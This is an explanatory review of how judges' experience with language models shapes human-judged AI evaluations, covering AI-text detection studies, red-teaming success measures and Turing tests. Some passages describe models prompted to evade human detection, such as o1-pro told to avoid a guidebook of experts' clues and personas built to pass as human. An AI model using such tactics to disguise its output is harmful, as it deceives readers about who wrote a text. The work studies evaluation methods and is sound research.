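# How judges' experience with AI affects human-judged AI evaluations

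## What does a human-judged evaluation measure, and what counts as expertise?

A human-judged evaluation of an AI system is a test whose score comes from the verdicts of people, called judges. Researchers and companies run such tests to learn whether readers can recognise machine-written text, which of two answers people prefer, or whether a model's safeguards withstand attempts to break them. The judges may be paid readers, website visitors, doctors or security specialists. They differ in how much they know about large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and that difference can determine the result.

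Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, gave the same 60 articles, half of them written by OpenAI's GPT-4o, to two small groups of readers. Four readers who did no writing with LLMs marked 57% of the AI articles as AI, but also about 52% of the human ones, which is close to guessing. Five readers who often used LLMs for writing work identified 93% of the AI articles and mislabeled about 3% of the human ones. Most of those five had first passed a trial of the task, so the researchers chose them partly for their skill at it. If the researchers had hired only the inexperienced readers, they would have concluded that GPT-4o's articles pass for human writing.

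### What the judge does

In a detection test, the judge decides whether a text came from a human or an AI. The judge may see one text at a time, compare a human text with an AI text, or hold a conversation. In a Turing test, for example, an interrogator questions a hidden witness and decides whether it is a person. In all these formats, the researcher knows the right answer.

Preference tests have no answer key. In a paired comparison, a judge sees two outputs for the same request and picks the better one. A statistical model such as Bradley–Terry, one of the methods in Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, uses many such choices to estimate a strength score for each system. A simpler summary is the win rate, the share of comparisons in which judges choose a system over its rival.

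The working definition of red teaming in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) is structured testing to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system. People try to make the system misbehave, for instance by getting a chatbot to give instructions it should refuse, and a common score is the share of attempts that succeed. The attacker or another person may decide what counts as success, but red teams now routinely use a second AI model for this, according to *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026). *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) points out that there is no standard definition of how to measure success. A red-team result can therefore depend on the experience of both the attacker and the person who grades the attempts.

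### Ability and leaning

Studies usually report detection results as two percentages. The true positive rate is the share of AI texts that the judge calls AI, and the false positive rate is the share of human texts that the judge calls AI. Neither rate is very informative on its own, since a judge who calls every text AI has a true positive rate of 100%.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for people picking out faint signals, turns the pair into two more useful numbers. It assumes that each text gives the judge a certain amount of evidence of machine writing, and that the judge says "AI" whenever the evidence passes some threshold. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the typical evidence from AI texts and the typical evidence from human texts, in units of their spread. The criterion, c, is where the threshold sits relative to the midpoint between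 them. The standard formulas, which *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) sets out, are:

d′ = z(true positive rate) − z(false positive rate)

c = −½[z(true positive rate) + z(false positive rate)]

Here z converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. A d′ of 0 means that the judge cannot tell the sources apart. c is positive when the judge is reluctant to say "AI" and negative when the judge says it readily. In the GPT-4o case, d′ calculated from the group averages was about 0.1 for the inexperienced readers and above 3 for the frequent users.

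Suppose two judges, Mara and Tom, each read 100 AI texts and 100 human ones. Mara labels 90 of the AI texts and 50 of the human ones as AI, while Tom labels 50 of the AI texts and 10 of the human ones as AI. Both are right 140 times out of 200, an accuracy of 70%, and both have the same sensitivity (d′ = 1.28). Their response bias differs, with Mara leaning towards "AI" (c = −0.64) and Tom towards "human" (c = +0.64). If 98% of the texts were AI-written, Mara's expected accuracy would rise to 89% and Tom's would fall to 51%, though neither would have become better or worse at telling AI texts from human ones.

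Good judges often reach rates of 0% or 100% on short tests, and z is infinite at both. The usual correction, which *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes, adds half to each count and one to each total, so 30 out of 30 becomes 30.5 out of 31. The correction limits d′ to a maximum that depends on the length of the test. A flawless judge gets about 4.3 with 30 texts of each kind, but only 2.8 with five of each.

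This calculation isn't possible with preference votes because they have no right answer. A researcher cannot tell from the votes alone whether a judge who keeps choosing the longer reply has noticed that it is better or just likes long replies, and both kinds of vote count toward the win rate.

### The judge as a hidden variable

A score in any of these tests depends on the system, the items (the particular texts or prompts), the judge and the conditions of judging. Educational researchers have long used generalisability theory to divide the variation in a set of scores among its sources. According to *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), studies of essay marking in that tradition established that the design and the population, as well as the instrument, determine how dependable a score is.

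Even the wording of the question can matter. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, showed people a short story and two answers to a question about it, one from a person and one from a GPT model. They asked some participants to pick the AI answer and others, looking at the same pairs, to pick the human one. With answers from GPT-5, d′ was 0.77 for people hunting the AI answer and 0.27 for people hunting the human answer. With the older GPT-4 the AI-hunters had reached 1.36. (That drop does not belong to the model alone, because the team also collected new human answers and recruited new judges. Nor do d′ values from pairs compare directly with those from single texts.)

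Judges' experience matters more for comparing systems because evaluations use very different kinds of judges. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) lists past red-teaming exercises that used expert red-teamers, domain experts, crowdworkers or the general public, with anywhere from under a hundred participants to over a thousand. There are good reasons for this variety. *Reality Check* (2025) gives experts the job of simulating sophisticated attacks and the public the job of finding failures that experts would not anticipate, such as those in another language or culture. But a 5% success rate means something different about a model when it comes from experts than when it comes from the public.

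The judge is a hidden variable because readers of a published result often cannot find out who the judges were. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) audited 1,603 papers from natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. The papers contained 2,667 tasks in which people labelled, rated or wrote text. The papers reported these people's expertise for 86.5% of the tasks but their training for only 18.7%, and papers that used people to evaluate models gave less detail than papers that used them to build datasets. The figure for expertise is less reassuring than it looks, because when two of the team's coders read the same paper, they agreed on the level of expertise only 52% of the time. The audit also uses "expertise" to mean knowledge of the subject, and none of its 26 categories covers experience with AI, so a paper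 could satisfy all of them without reporting how familiar its judges were with AI.

Older machine-learning papers are even vaguer about who counts as an expert. Díaz and Smith (2024), in *What Makes An Expert?*, reviewed 112 publications that mention experts or non-experts and found that 51 gave no explicit criteria for who qualified. In one of them, the "experts in biology" were three graduate students and an undergraduate. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, see a wider habit behind this, which is that AI researchers seldom treat human ratings as measurements with systematic error. Statistical models that include the judge as a variable are one remedy.

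### Five things called expertise

"Expert" can mean that a judge is familiar with LLMs, has experience with the specific task, knows the domain, or has practice or training in judging. It can even refer to effort, since a well-paid professional may work more carefully than a hurried volunteer. People who have one of these qualities often lack the others.

LLM familiarity is how much a judge has used or knows about these systems in general. It is the easiest kind of experience to ask about but probably the least reliable guide to skill, since someone can use a chatbot every day for help with spreadsheets and never examine its prose closely. One of the four weak detectors in the GPT-4o case used LLMs daily, but not for writing. The strong detectors had experience with the specific task or something very close to it. Several worked as editors and proofreaders, and they knew the recurring faults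 of AI drafts. In red teaming, the equivalent is experience writing prompts that get around models' restrictions.

Domain expertise is skill in the subject, such as translation, fiction or medicine, regardless of what the judge knows about AI. Machine-learning papers have mostly used "expertise" in this sense. Where Díaz and Smith could identify a basis for the expertise, it was usually a qualification, a profession or time spent in a field. A physician may catch a dangerous dose in medical advice but be unable to tell whether a chatbot wrote it. People with neither domain expertise nor unusual LLM familiarity are lay judges, and many evaluations use them because they resemble the public that will use the system.

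Training can improve people's skill even without any history of using AI. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* (2026), analysts sorted pictures before and after a lesson on the traces that image generators leave. Their sensitivity (d′) rose by 0.36, while their response bias (c) moved towards "AI" by a statistically insignificant 0.12. The lesson used 50 AI images and only seven real ones, but these results help to rule out that it mainly taught analysts to say "AI" more often.

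Careless judges and ignorant ones produce similar scores, so effort gets mistaken for expertise. Russell and colleagues required a written explanation for every verdict, partly to make sure their judges read the articles, after crowdworkers in an earlier study had spent only a few seconds "reading" long texts. Tiredness may matter too. In *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), people rated news items as human or machine-made, and accuracy improved over the first 15 to 20 items, then declined after about 30. This evidence is suggestive at best. The median participant rated only 12 items, so the decline was measured on an unusually persistent minority. The published totals are also inconsistent, since 2,318 judgments from 1,054 people is about two each, but the stated minimum is five.

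### What self-reports pick up

Evaluators learn most of what they know about judges' experience by asking the judges. In *How to Assess AI Literacy*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave 288 teachers and trainee teachers in Taiwan a questionnaire about their AI skills and a multiple-choice test of the same skills. The correlations between the two ranged from 0.07 to 0.24, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, so self-ratings account for at most about 6% of the variation in test scores. The review *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) pools three such comparisons, all from a single research programme, and reports a correlation of 0.055, with a margin of error that includes zero.

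Those questionnaires asked people to rate their own ability. Asking how often they use a chatbot requires less self-knowledge and may well work better, but it doesn't measure what they use it for, how well they know the subject, what training they have had in judging, or whether they read the responses to the end.

This matters when studies seem to disagree. Loth and colleagues report that "domain expertise" predicts accuracy in spotting machine-written news, with a correlation of 0.35. But their participants had rated their familiarity with fake news, not with journalism or LLMs. About 98% of the items were also machine-written, so a suspicious reader like Mara would have scored well without being more discerning. The result is therefore hard to count for or against the idea that experience with AI helps.

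Zhao and colleagues asked participants how much they used chatbots. Chatbot use made no difference to how well people told GPT-4's answers from human ones. With GPT-5, it helped people who were looking for the AI answer but not those looking for the human one. This mostly null result and the near-perfect accuracy of the readers of the GPT-4o articles can both be true, because the studies tested different people on different material. Zhao and colleagues took one judgment from each participant, on answers to questions about short stories, and relied on self-reported chatbot use. The near-perfect readers worked with AI prose and judged whole articles. Neither finding settles what "experience with AI" does in general.

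## Do people who often use language models detect AI-written text better?

Some people who often use language models detect AI-written text much better than others do. The best evidence is still the study by Russell and colleagues. After judging the 60 GPT-4o articles, the five frequent users judged another 240 articles, which the researchers designed to be increasingly deceptive, and they stayed accurate as a group. But larger studies of ordinary readers, and of professionals such as teachers and translators, mostly report results close to chance. Much of this disagreement comes from how Russell and colleagues found their five readers, and much of the rest from what each study gave people to read.

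### Five rounds of articles

Each round had 60 nonfiction articles in English, nearly all under about 1,000 words. Thirty came from American publications such as the *New York Times* and *Scientific American*. For each of these, a model wrote an article of about the same length from the same title and subtitle, so readers could not use the topic to tell which were AI-written. The researchers hired readers through the freelancing site Upwork and paid them $2 an article. Readers judged whether a person or AI wrote each article, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, highlighted passages and wrote a paragraph of explanation. The researchers did not tell them which judgments were right.

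The researchers called the five frequent users "experts" and the other four readers "nonexperts", meaning that they had never used LLMs, had used them only a few times, or used them for things other than writing. The exact true and false positive rates from the first round give these sensitivities:

nonexperts: d′ = z(0.567) − z(0.525) = 0.17 − 0.06 ≈ 0.1

experts: d′ = z(0.927) − z(0.033) = 1.45 + 1.84 ≈ 3.3

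One table in the paper gives false positive rates of 51.7% and 4.0% instead, but using them barely changes the result. Neither group leaned much towards one answer (c is about −0.1 for the nonexperts and 0.2 for the experts), so the gap comes almost entirely from ability. The nonexperts didn't know they were guessing, and their average confidence was 4.03 out of 5, against 4.39 for the experts, so an evaluator could not have picked out the good judges by asking how confident they were.

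Only the experts took part in the later rounds. The averages below come from their individual rates.

| Source of the AI articles | Average expert: true positives (false positives) | Weakest expert: true positives | Majority vote: true positives (false positives) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.7% (3.3%) | 86.7% | 100% (0%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0% (10.0%) | 80.0% | 100% (0%) |
| GPT-4o, paraphrased | 94.7% (4.0%) | 86.7% | 100% (0%) |
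| o1-pro | 79.3% (3.3%) | 16.7% | 96.7% (0%) |
| o1-pro, "humanised" | 74.0% (7.3%) | 0% | 100% (0%) |

For the last round, the researchers paid the experts to list the clues they looked for, compiled the lists into a guidebook, and gave it to o1-pro, an OpenAI reasoning model from late 2024, with instructions to avoid everything in it. The majority vote of the five experts was still right on every article. Its only mistake across all 300 articles was in an earlier round, on an o1-pro article about a possible hidden planet in the solar system.

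That figure is for the panel's majority vote, and no single reader was as accurate. Individual accuracy over the 300 articles ranged from 79% to 96% and averaged 91%. Voting removes many individual errors. If five readers each caught 87% of AI articles, the experts' overall average, and made their mistakes independently, a majority of them would catch 98%. A publisher who relied on one such reader could expect about one wrong verdict in eleven, compared with one in 300 for the panel.

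The weakest results in the last two rows are from Annotator 3, who seemed an ideal judge, being a copyeditor and proofreader with a master's degree who used ChatGPT daily. Annotator 3 caught 26 of the 30 GPT-4o articles and all 30 from Claude, but only five of the 30 from o1-pro and none of the humanised ones. Annotator 3 took informality as a sign of a human writer and, without feedback, could not find out that this rule no longer worked on o1-pro, which uses contractions and slang. With the correction for extreme rates, d′ fell from about 2.5 on GPT-4o to 1.2 on o1-pro and roughly zero on the humanised articles. The criterion rose from 0.2 to 1.5 and then 1.9, which means Annotator 3 also became very reluctant to answer "AI".

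Annotator 2 had a milder problem with Claude, labelling 30% of the human articles in that round as AI, up from none in the first round. This annotator had never used Claude and relied heavily on words that ChatGPT overuses. Three other experts who had never used Claude still caught at least 96.7% of its articles, slightly more than the one expert who had used it. For most readers, experience with one model seems to carry over to another, at least among models of that generation.

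### What the experts noticed

The two groups often looked at the same features of a text but drew different conclusions. Nonexperts treated any fancy word as a sign of AI, while experts knew the particular words that models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial". The human articles had more grammatical slips than the AI ones, but nonexperts expected the opposite. Nonexperts also attributed neutral prose to AI, which produced many of their false positives because journalism is often neutral.

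The experts mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations, sentence structure in 36%, and grammar and originality in about a quarter each. These shares are approximate because GPT-4o sorted the explanations, using categories that the researchers had worked out by hand. Individual experts focused on different clues. One noticed names, and an Emily or a Sarah appeared in 63% of the GPT-4o articles and 70% of the Claude ones. Another concentrated on whether quotations sounded like speech, and a third on whether the article had specific details and a clear purpose. Readers who use different clues tend to make different mistakes, which helps to explain why the majority vote did so well.

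Knowing which words AI models tend to overuse can also mislead experts. When they mistook human writing for AI text, 31% of their explanations mentioned vocabulary, typically because the writer had used "delve" or "crucial".

### How the experts were chosen

The study began with five readers of mixed backgrounds. Four performed near chance and became the nonexperts. The fifth, who edited LLM-generated text every day, was almost perfect. According to the paper's main text, the researchers then recruited four more people with backgrounds like the fifth reader's, and all four did similarly well. According to a fuller account in an appendix, the researchers recruited ten people who had edited LLM-generated text, used LLMs frequently and worked in editing or writing. Each was tested on five articles that at least three of the original readers had misjudged. Five got four or more right and moved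 on to the rest of the 60 articles, and four of them reached the required score of 54.

So the experts were accurate in the first round partly because they had to be accurate to count as experts. The researchers did not screen the nonexperts this way. The difference between 92.7% and 56.7% therefore overstates how much better a typical frequent user would do, because it leaves out six of the ten frequent users the researchers tried.

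This selection doesn't mean the experts were just lucky. Someone guessing has about a 19% chance of passing the five-article test but almost no chance of getting 54 out of 60. More importantly, all the articles after the first round were new, and the experts did just as well on the next two sets. If luck had put them in the group, their scores would have dropped. The researchers also said they were looking for the upper limit of human performance, and screening is a sensible way to find it.

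Readers can mistake the upper limit of frequent users' accuracy for the average. The paper's title generalizes about people who frequently use ChatGPT for writing. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of suspicions about AI authorship in Amazon reviews, cites the paper as showing that annotators who use LLMs daily for writing are highly accurate. But three of the five experts used LLMs weekly, and one of the nonexperts used them daily.

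That nonexpert, who worked in finance and operations, is the study's only evidence that heavy use of LLMs for purposes other than writing doesn't help. The other three nonexperts all did some work with text (a writer, a transcriber who also edited, and a tutor who wrote advertising copy) but had little or no experience with LLMs. Their results suggest that skill with language isn't enough by itself. The experts had experience with both language work and writing with LLMs. The study didn't include people who write with LLMs all the time but have no professional background in language, such as students or marketing managers, so it can't show whether writing with LLMs is sufficient or whether professional experience with language is also necessary.

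Detection also depends on genre, and the same people could be guessing on one kind of text and moderately good on another. In the pilot, the original five readers judged short stories as well as articles, with the human stories taken from a Reddit forum. The printed false positive rates for stories are very high, at 93.3% even for the expert, but the column probably shows the share of human stories labelled correctly, since the text says that nonexperts did better on stories than on articles. If so, the nonexperts had a d′ of about 1.1 on stories and 0.1 on articles. The stories may have been easier because Reddit writers type in capitals and shorten "you" to "u", and the model hadn't been told to imitate them.

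### A test with LLM researchers

The nearest thing to a replication, in a different population, comes from *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2025). Its 19 judges were native speakers of nine languages, and all were LLM researchers or practitioners, from undergraduates to postdocs. They judged nearly 9,000 examples. Their average accuracy was 87.6%, and all the judges scored at least 97% on answers from a Chinese question-and-answer site. Nobody had selected them for skill at detection, so the result suggests that high accuracy may be fairly common among people who work closely with these systems.

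The task was easier than the one Russell and colleagues set, for several reasons. Most judges saw a human text and an AI text side by side and had to say which was human. Choosing between two texts is easier than judging one alone, so 87.6% accuracy corresponds to a d′ of roughly 1.6 in pairs but about 2.3 for single texts. Some judges had also seen labelled examples beforehand. Judges could also use formatting rather than prose to tell the texts apart. The AI texts often had bullet points and visible formatting symbols, while many of the human texts were plain blocks, perhaps because of how they had been collected.

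The experts' accuracy was indistinguishable from guessing on some material, at 50.1% on Arabic tweets and 50.7% on Vietnamese Wikipedia text. Wang and colleagues attribute this to tweets being short and to models having memorised much of Wikipedia. Their results show that people familiar with LLMs can detect AI-written text well, but the study had no lay judges for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the experts' success comes from that familiarity.

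In *Stylometry can reveal artificial intelligence authorship, but humans struggle*, Silva and colleagues found that experienced journal editorial board members had difficulty telling AI papers from human ones, but those with prior LLM experience were more accurate. This comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of LLM familiarity because the judges shared an occupation, though people who choose to try LLMs may differ from their colleagues in other ways.

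### Ordinary readers

Studies with hundreds of participants have found much weaker detection. On Loth and colleagues' website, JudgeGPT, people used sliders to rate short pieces of news from "certainly machine" to "certainly human" and from fake to legitimate, and to record how familiar they were with the topic. Six models produced the machine text, ranging from GPT-4o to small open models such as Mistral 7B. The average source rating for each model fell between 0.44 and 0.55, where 0.5 means undecided, and people rated human and machine text almost identically (a difference of 0.04 standard deviations).

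The large number of participants makes this finding look more precise than it is. If participants saw items in proportion to the number from each source, only about 46 of the 2,318 judgments were of human-written items. The margin of error for the difference between the two sources would then be roughly ±0.3 standard deviations. The estimate is still precise enough to show that the average participant was much worse at detecting AI text than Russell and colleagues' experts, whose d′ was ten times that margin.

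The study by Loth and colleagues is a weaker source on what makes a good judge. A habit of suspicion could explain the correlation between familiarity with fake news and accuracy, and they identified a cluster of "Skeptics" who gave low ratings to everything. The correlation may also rest on far fewer people than the 1,054 who took part, because the figures for political orientation (r = −0.10, p = 0.12) imply a sample of around 240. The questionnaire asked about familiarity with AI, the variable of most interest here, but the published findings don't include it.

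*TURING* (Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues, 2026) has a better balance of texts, with 500 across ten genres, half written by humans and half by LLMs. The study collected verdicts from 214 people and kept 7,943 judgments after quality checks. Accuracy was about 59%, which would mean a d′ of roughly 0.5 for judges with no leaning, though these judges leaned slightly towards "human". Structured and factual formats were easier to judge than complex genres, and some models were easier to spot than others. Accuracy also varied with the judges' personal characteristics, except for age. This supports the idea that the judge affects the score, but it isn't evidence about LLM use in particular.

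*Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (Meng, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest negative result, finding no detectable relation between familiarity with LLMs and accuracy. It asked 288 people in the UK, from a sample recruited to match the population by age, sex and ethnicity, to judge whether 50 product reviews were real or fake. Participants first rated their familiarity with LLMs on a five-point scale from "never used" to "use professionally". Their overall accuracy was 50.8%. They called 35.8% of the AI reviews fake, but also 34.2% of the real ones, so d′ was only about 0.04.

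This result is sound, but it is better evidence that the reviews were hard to tell apart than that familiarity doesn't help. If nobody can do a task, no kind of experience will predict who does it well. Random guessing on 50 reviews would produce accuracy scores with a standard deviation of 0.07, and the participants' scores had a standard deviation of 0.08, so there was hardly any real difference between people for familiarity to explain.

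The texts were also very hard to judge. The human reviews averaged 36 words and the AI reviews 66, while the articles in the Russell study were usually 600 to 800 words long. Meng and colleagues had told o1 to add typos, slang and uneven punctuation. They expected participants to finish all 50 reviews in about ten minutes, or 12 seconds each, whereas Russell and colleagues' readers spent five minutes or more on an article. Few participants were heavy users, either. Average familiarity was 2.02 for men and 1.55 for women, which is no higher than "occasionally used" whether the scale starts at zero or one.

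The same judges can detect AI text better in some kinds of writing than in others. *Can human intelligence safeguard against artificial intelligence?* (Chein, Martinez and Barone, 2024) reports an experiment in which about 200 people judged text from GPT-3.5. Wang and colleagues list the judges' accuracy as 57% for news but 78% for social media comments. The best predictor of individual skill was fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. People who spent more time on smartphones and social media were more likely to mistake AI text for human writing, so general digital experience does not substitute for experience with LLMs.

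PsyPost's *People remain blissfully ignorant of AI use in everyday messages* describes research in which heavy users of generative AI were no more likely than others to suspect that a message came from AI. But nobody had asked them to look for AI, and someone who detects it well when asked might not think to check while reading email.

### Teachers, surgeons and translators

If close reading or knowledge of the subject were enough to detect AI-written text, professionals should do well on texts from their own field. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviews 30 studies of human detection from 2025 and early 2026, many of which used such professionals as judges.

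| Judges | Number | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| University lecturers | 63 | German academic writing | Identified 57% of AI texts and 64% of human ones |
| Trainee teachers | 60 | School essays | 49.9% correct |
| Mental-health clinicians | 45 | Advice to newspaper readers | No reliable discrimination |
| Oral and facial surgeons | 20 | Research manuscripts | 54% correct |
| University English instructors | 20 | Translations into Arabic | Identified 28% of machine translations |
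| Medical-school admissions readers | 17 | Personal statements | 56% correct |
| Physical-therapy admissions raters | 2 | Personal statements | 97% and 99% correct |
| Poets | 2 | Poetry | Both identified the AI poem |

Most of these groups performed at or slightly above chance. The lecturers had a d′ of about 0.5, similar to that of the mixed participants in the TURING study. The 28% for machine translations is only a true positive rate, so it doesn't show that the instructors did worse than chance. Instructors who rarely accused anyone of using a machine would get the same figure.

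The two very small panels at the bottom of the table did far better. The physical-therapy raters judged the same kind of document that the 17 medical-school readers judged poorly. They may have been unusually good at detection, or their AI-written statements may have been easier to spot, but a sample of two people is too small to tell which.

Ramos concludes that humans in general are unreliable detectors, which is a fair summary of the averages. The review's statistics are less useful for finding exceptions, because its confidence intervals use the number of judges as the sample size, regardless of how many texts each one read. Even a perfect score from two people can't count as better than chance. By the same method, Russell and colleagues' five experts, who were right 91% of the time over 300 articles, would have an interval starting at about 47%. The review also classifies judges mainly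 by occupation, so it is good evidence that domain expertise seldom helps much but leaves LLM familiarity largely untested.

In *Can professional translators identify machine-generated text?*, Farrell (2026) asked 69 professional translators in Milan to read three Italian short stories on paper and rate how likely each was to be artificial. ChatGPT-4o wrote two of the stories, and the novelist Alberto Moravia wrote the third. Farrell had chosen the AI stories that most often fooled students in an earlier experiment. Of the 68 translators who gave complete ratings, 11 clearly separated the AI stories from Moravia's. Nine others separated them just as clearly but mistook Moravia's story for AI writing and the AI stories for human writing. Years of experience made no significant difference.

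Farrell argues that the 11 used analytical skill, because the probability of that many succeeding by luck was only 2.5%. This calculation assumes that a guesser would consider it equally likely that none, one, two or all three stories were human. Farrell acknowledges that the probability rises to 13% if guessers assumed at least one was human. The nine reversed verdicts are a bigger problem for the argument, because they mean that 20 translators noticed a strong difference between the stories but split almost evenly on which were machine-written. A plausible explanation is that they could distinguish two kinds of prose but didn't know which kind an LLM writes. Russell and colleagues' experts did know, but Farrell didn't measure the translators' use of LLMs, so this explanation is a guess.

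### How common the skill is, and what produces it

It is well established that some people can identify AI-written articles with few mistakes and without formal training. Nobody has measured how common they are. Four of Russell and colleagues' ten recruits passed the screening test, but with so few people, the true share among similar editors and writers could be between about 17% and 69%. The test was also strict enough that a reader who could get 80% of such difficult articles right would fail it about a quarter of the time.

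Averages from large studies can't rule out a skilled minority. If 5% of participants were right 95% of the time and everyone else guessed, overall accuracy would be 52%. To find those people, a study has to give each participant many human-written and AI-written texts. Zhao and colleagues' experiment with short-story answers collected only one judgment per person, Farrell's translators read three stories, and JudgeGPT's participants saw almost no human-written text. Meng and colleagues collected enough judgments, and a skilled minority of that size would have raised the standard deviation of their scores to about 0.12 instead of 0.08. Such readers were therefore probably rare or absent in their sample, or their skill didn't help with a 50-word review.

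The source of the skill is just as uncertain. People who edit AI drafts know where the text came from, so they may learn from seeing thousands of correctly labelled examples. Readers can learn from labels, since Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, improved Czech speakers' accuracy by telling them after each answer whether they were right. But editors may have been unusually attentive readers before they used LLMs, and the link with fluid intelligence suggests that general ability plays a part. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to recruit language professionals and other people, with and without experience of writing with LLMs in each group, and give everyone the same articles without first screening participants for accuracy.

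## Does knowing about language models help an interrogator in a Turing test?

Interrogators who say they know more about language models have not been reliably better at Turing tests. Players in a public test in 2023 did better if they reported some knowledge, but participants in a 2024 test and in three experiments published in 2026 did not. All these interrogators were volunteers, students or paid participants, so the results don't show how well a specialist could do. Expertise should help more in a Turing test than in judging articles, because an interrogator can use it to choose the questions as well as to interpret the replies.

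### Two versions of the test

Turing (1950) started from a party game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which. In the three-party Turing test, the interrogator talks to a person and a machine at the same time and has to decide which is the person. Copeland (2000) calls the person the foil, who tries to help the interrogator, while the machine may do anything it can to cause a mistake. Researchers now usually call both of them witnesses. The machine wins when the interrogator picks it as the human, so a perfect imitation would win about 50% of the time.

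A two-party test, which has only one witness, is easier to organise than a three-party test, but the score depends partly on how inclined the interrogator is to answer "human" or "AI". In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) ran a two-party test with 500 people from Prolific, a website that pays research participants. Interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human in 54% of games, which looks like guessing, but they judged real people to be human in only 67%. They answered "AI" for 46% of the GPT-4 witnesses and 33% of the humans, which gives a d′ of about 0.3, a weak but real ability to tell them apart. In a three-party test, a trusting interrogator can't call both witnesses human, so general trust or suspicion has much less effect on the score.

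Turing said little about who the interrogators should be. In his 1950 paper, he predicted how an "average interrogator" would do after five minutes, but didn't specify the population. In the BBC discussion *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (1952), he replaced the single interrogator with a jury and required the machine to fool a "considerable proportion" of the jurors. They could ask anything, according to IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*. Turing added that they should not be expert about machines. This excludes computer scientists, but it now allows both people who have never used a chatbot and people who use one all day.

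### The public test of 2023

Jones and Bergen (2023), in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, ran a two-party test on a public website and recruited players through social media. Games lasted up to five minutes. They removed games in which a player had met an AI three times running, because such players had begun to assume that every witness was an AI. That left 4,730 games, 793 of them with human witnesses. GPT-4 passed as human in 49.7% of 855 games with the best prompt, which told it to be young, sassy and careless about spelling. Human witnesses passed in 66% of their games, and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, passed in 22%.

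Players who reported more knowledge of LLMs were more accurate (z = 2.59). Here z is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, so a value this large makes chance an unlikely explanation but doesn't measure the size of the advantage. The result was similar when the researchers used d′ instead of accuracy, so knowledgeable players weren't just more inclined to answer "AI". Most of the difference was between players who reported no knowledge and those who reported some. How often players used chatbots made no detectable difference. The result is therefore stronger evidence that knowing nothing about LLMs was a handicap in 2023 than that more knowledge kept helping.

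Accuracy also rose with the number of games a player had completed (z = 7.43). Players may have learned with practice, but they also decided for themselves when to stop. About 47% played once and 88% played fewer than four times. If people who did well at first enjoyed the game more and kept playing, accuracy would be higher in later games even if nobody had improved. Jones and Bergen let the effect of practice differ between interrogators in their statistical model, but players with only one game provide no information about improvement.

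Accuracy may also have risen because players grew more suspicious. About five in six games had an AI witness, so answering "AI" more often would have raised a player's accuracy without any improvement in skill. This can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy rose with human witnesses too, though the evidence for that is much weaker (z = 2.5, compared with 7.2 for AI witnesses).

Players' experience also affected the comparison between AI witnesses. The best prompt, code-named Dragon, was used in 855 games, 709 of them with first-time players. Another GPT-4 prompt, November, was used in 446 games, only 87 of them with first-time players. November passed in 43% of those 87 games but 31% of its games overall, which implies a pass rate of about 28% with returning players. Dragon's pass rate was 19 percentage points higher than November's overall, but only eight points higher among first-time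 players. Dragon was probably still the better prompt, since it also led among returning players, but part of its overall lead came from having less experienced interrogators.

Jones and Bergen treated these findings as exploratory. Before collecting data for the 2024 test, they publicly registered a prediction that interrogators with more knowledge of LLMs would do better, and the prediction failed. Chatbot use didn't help either. Younger interrogators were more accurate. Jones and Bergen thought this might reflect greater exposure to new technology, but age did not predict accuracy in their later tests.

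The 2024 test was better controlled than the public one because participants could not choose how many games to play, but it was less sensitive. About 400 of the 500 participants were interrogators, and each gave one verdict. Comparing the more knowledgeable half of the interrogators with the less knowledgeable half would give a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the test could easily have missed a modest advantage.

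### Students and paid participants

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, first released as a preprint in 2025, Jones and Bergen (2026) ran nearly the same test on 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 Prolific workers. Each person played eight rounds of up to five minutes, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. Some models had only brief instructions to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others were also given a "persona", which told them to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

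| AI witness | Win rate against students | Win rate against Prolific workers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 45% | 65% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 405B without persona | 26% | 47% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% |

Students and Prolific workers both chose GPT-4.5 with a persona over the real person most of the time. For other systems, the results differed between the two groups. Llama with a persona was about level with the human witnesses in the student games, but it clearly beat them in the Prolific games. Students reliably detected GPT-4.5 and Llama without personas, while the Prolific workers' results with the same two systems were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. If the researchers had tested only Prolific workers, they could have concluded that these models pass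 without a persona. The number of games doesn't explain the difference, because the students played fewer games against these two systems than the Prolific workers did.

Across all the games, the students picked the human 61% of the time, and the Prolific workers did so 47% of the time. UC San Diego's press article *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* describes the students' performance as "slightly better", which understates the gap of 14 percentage points.

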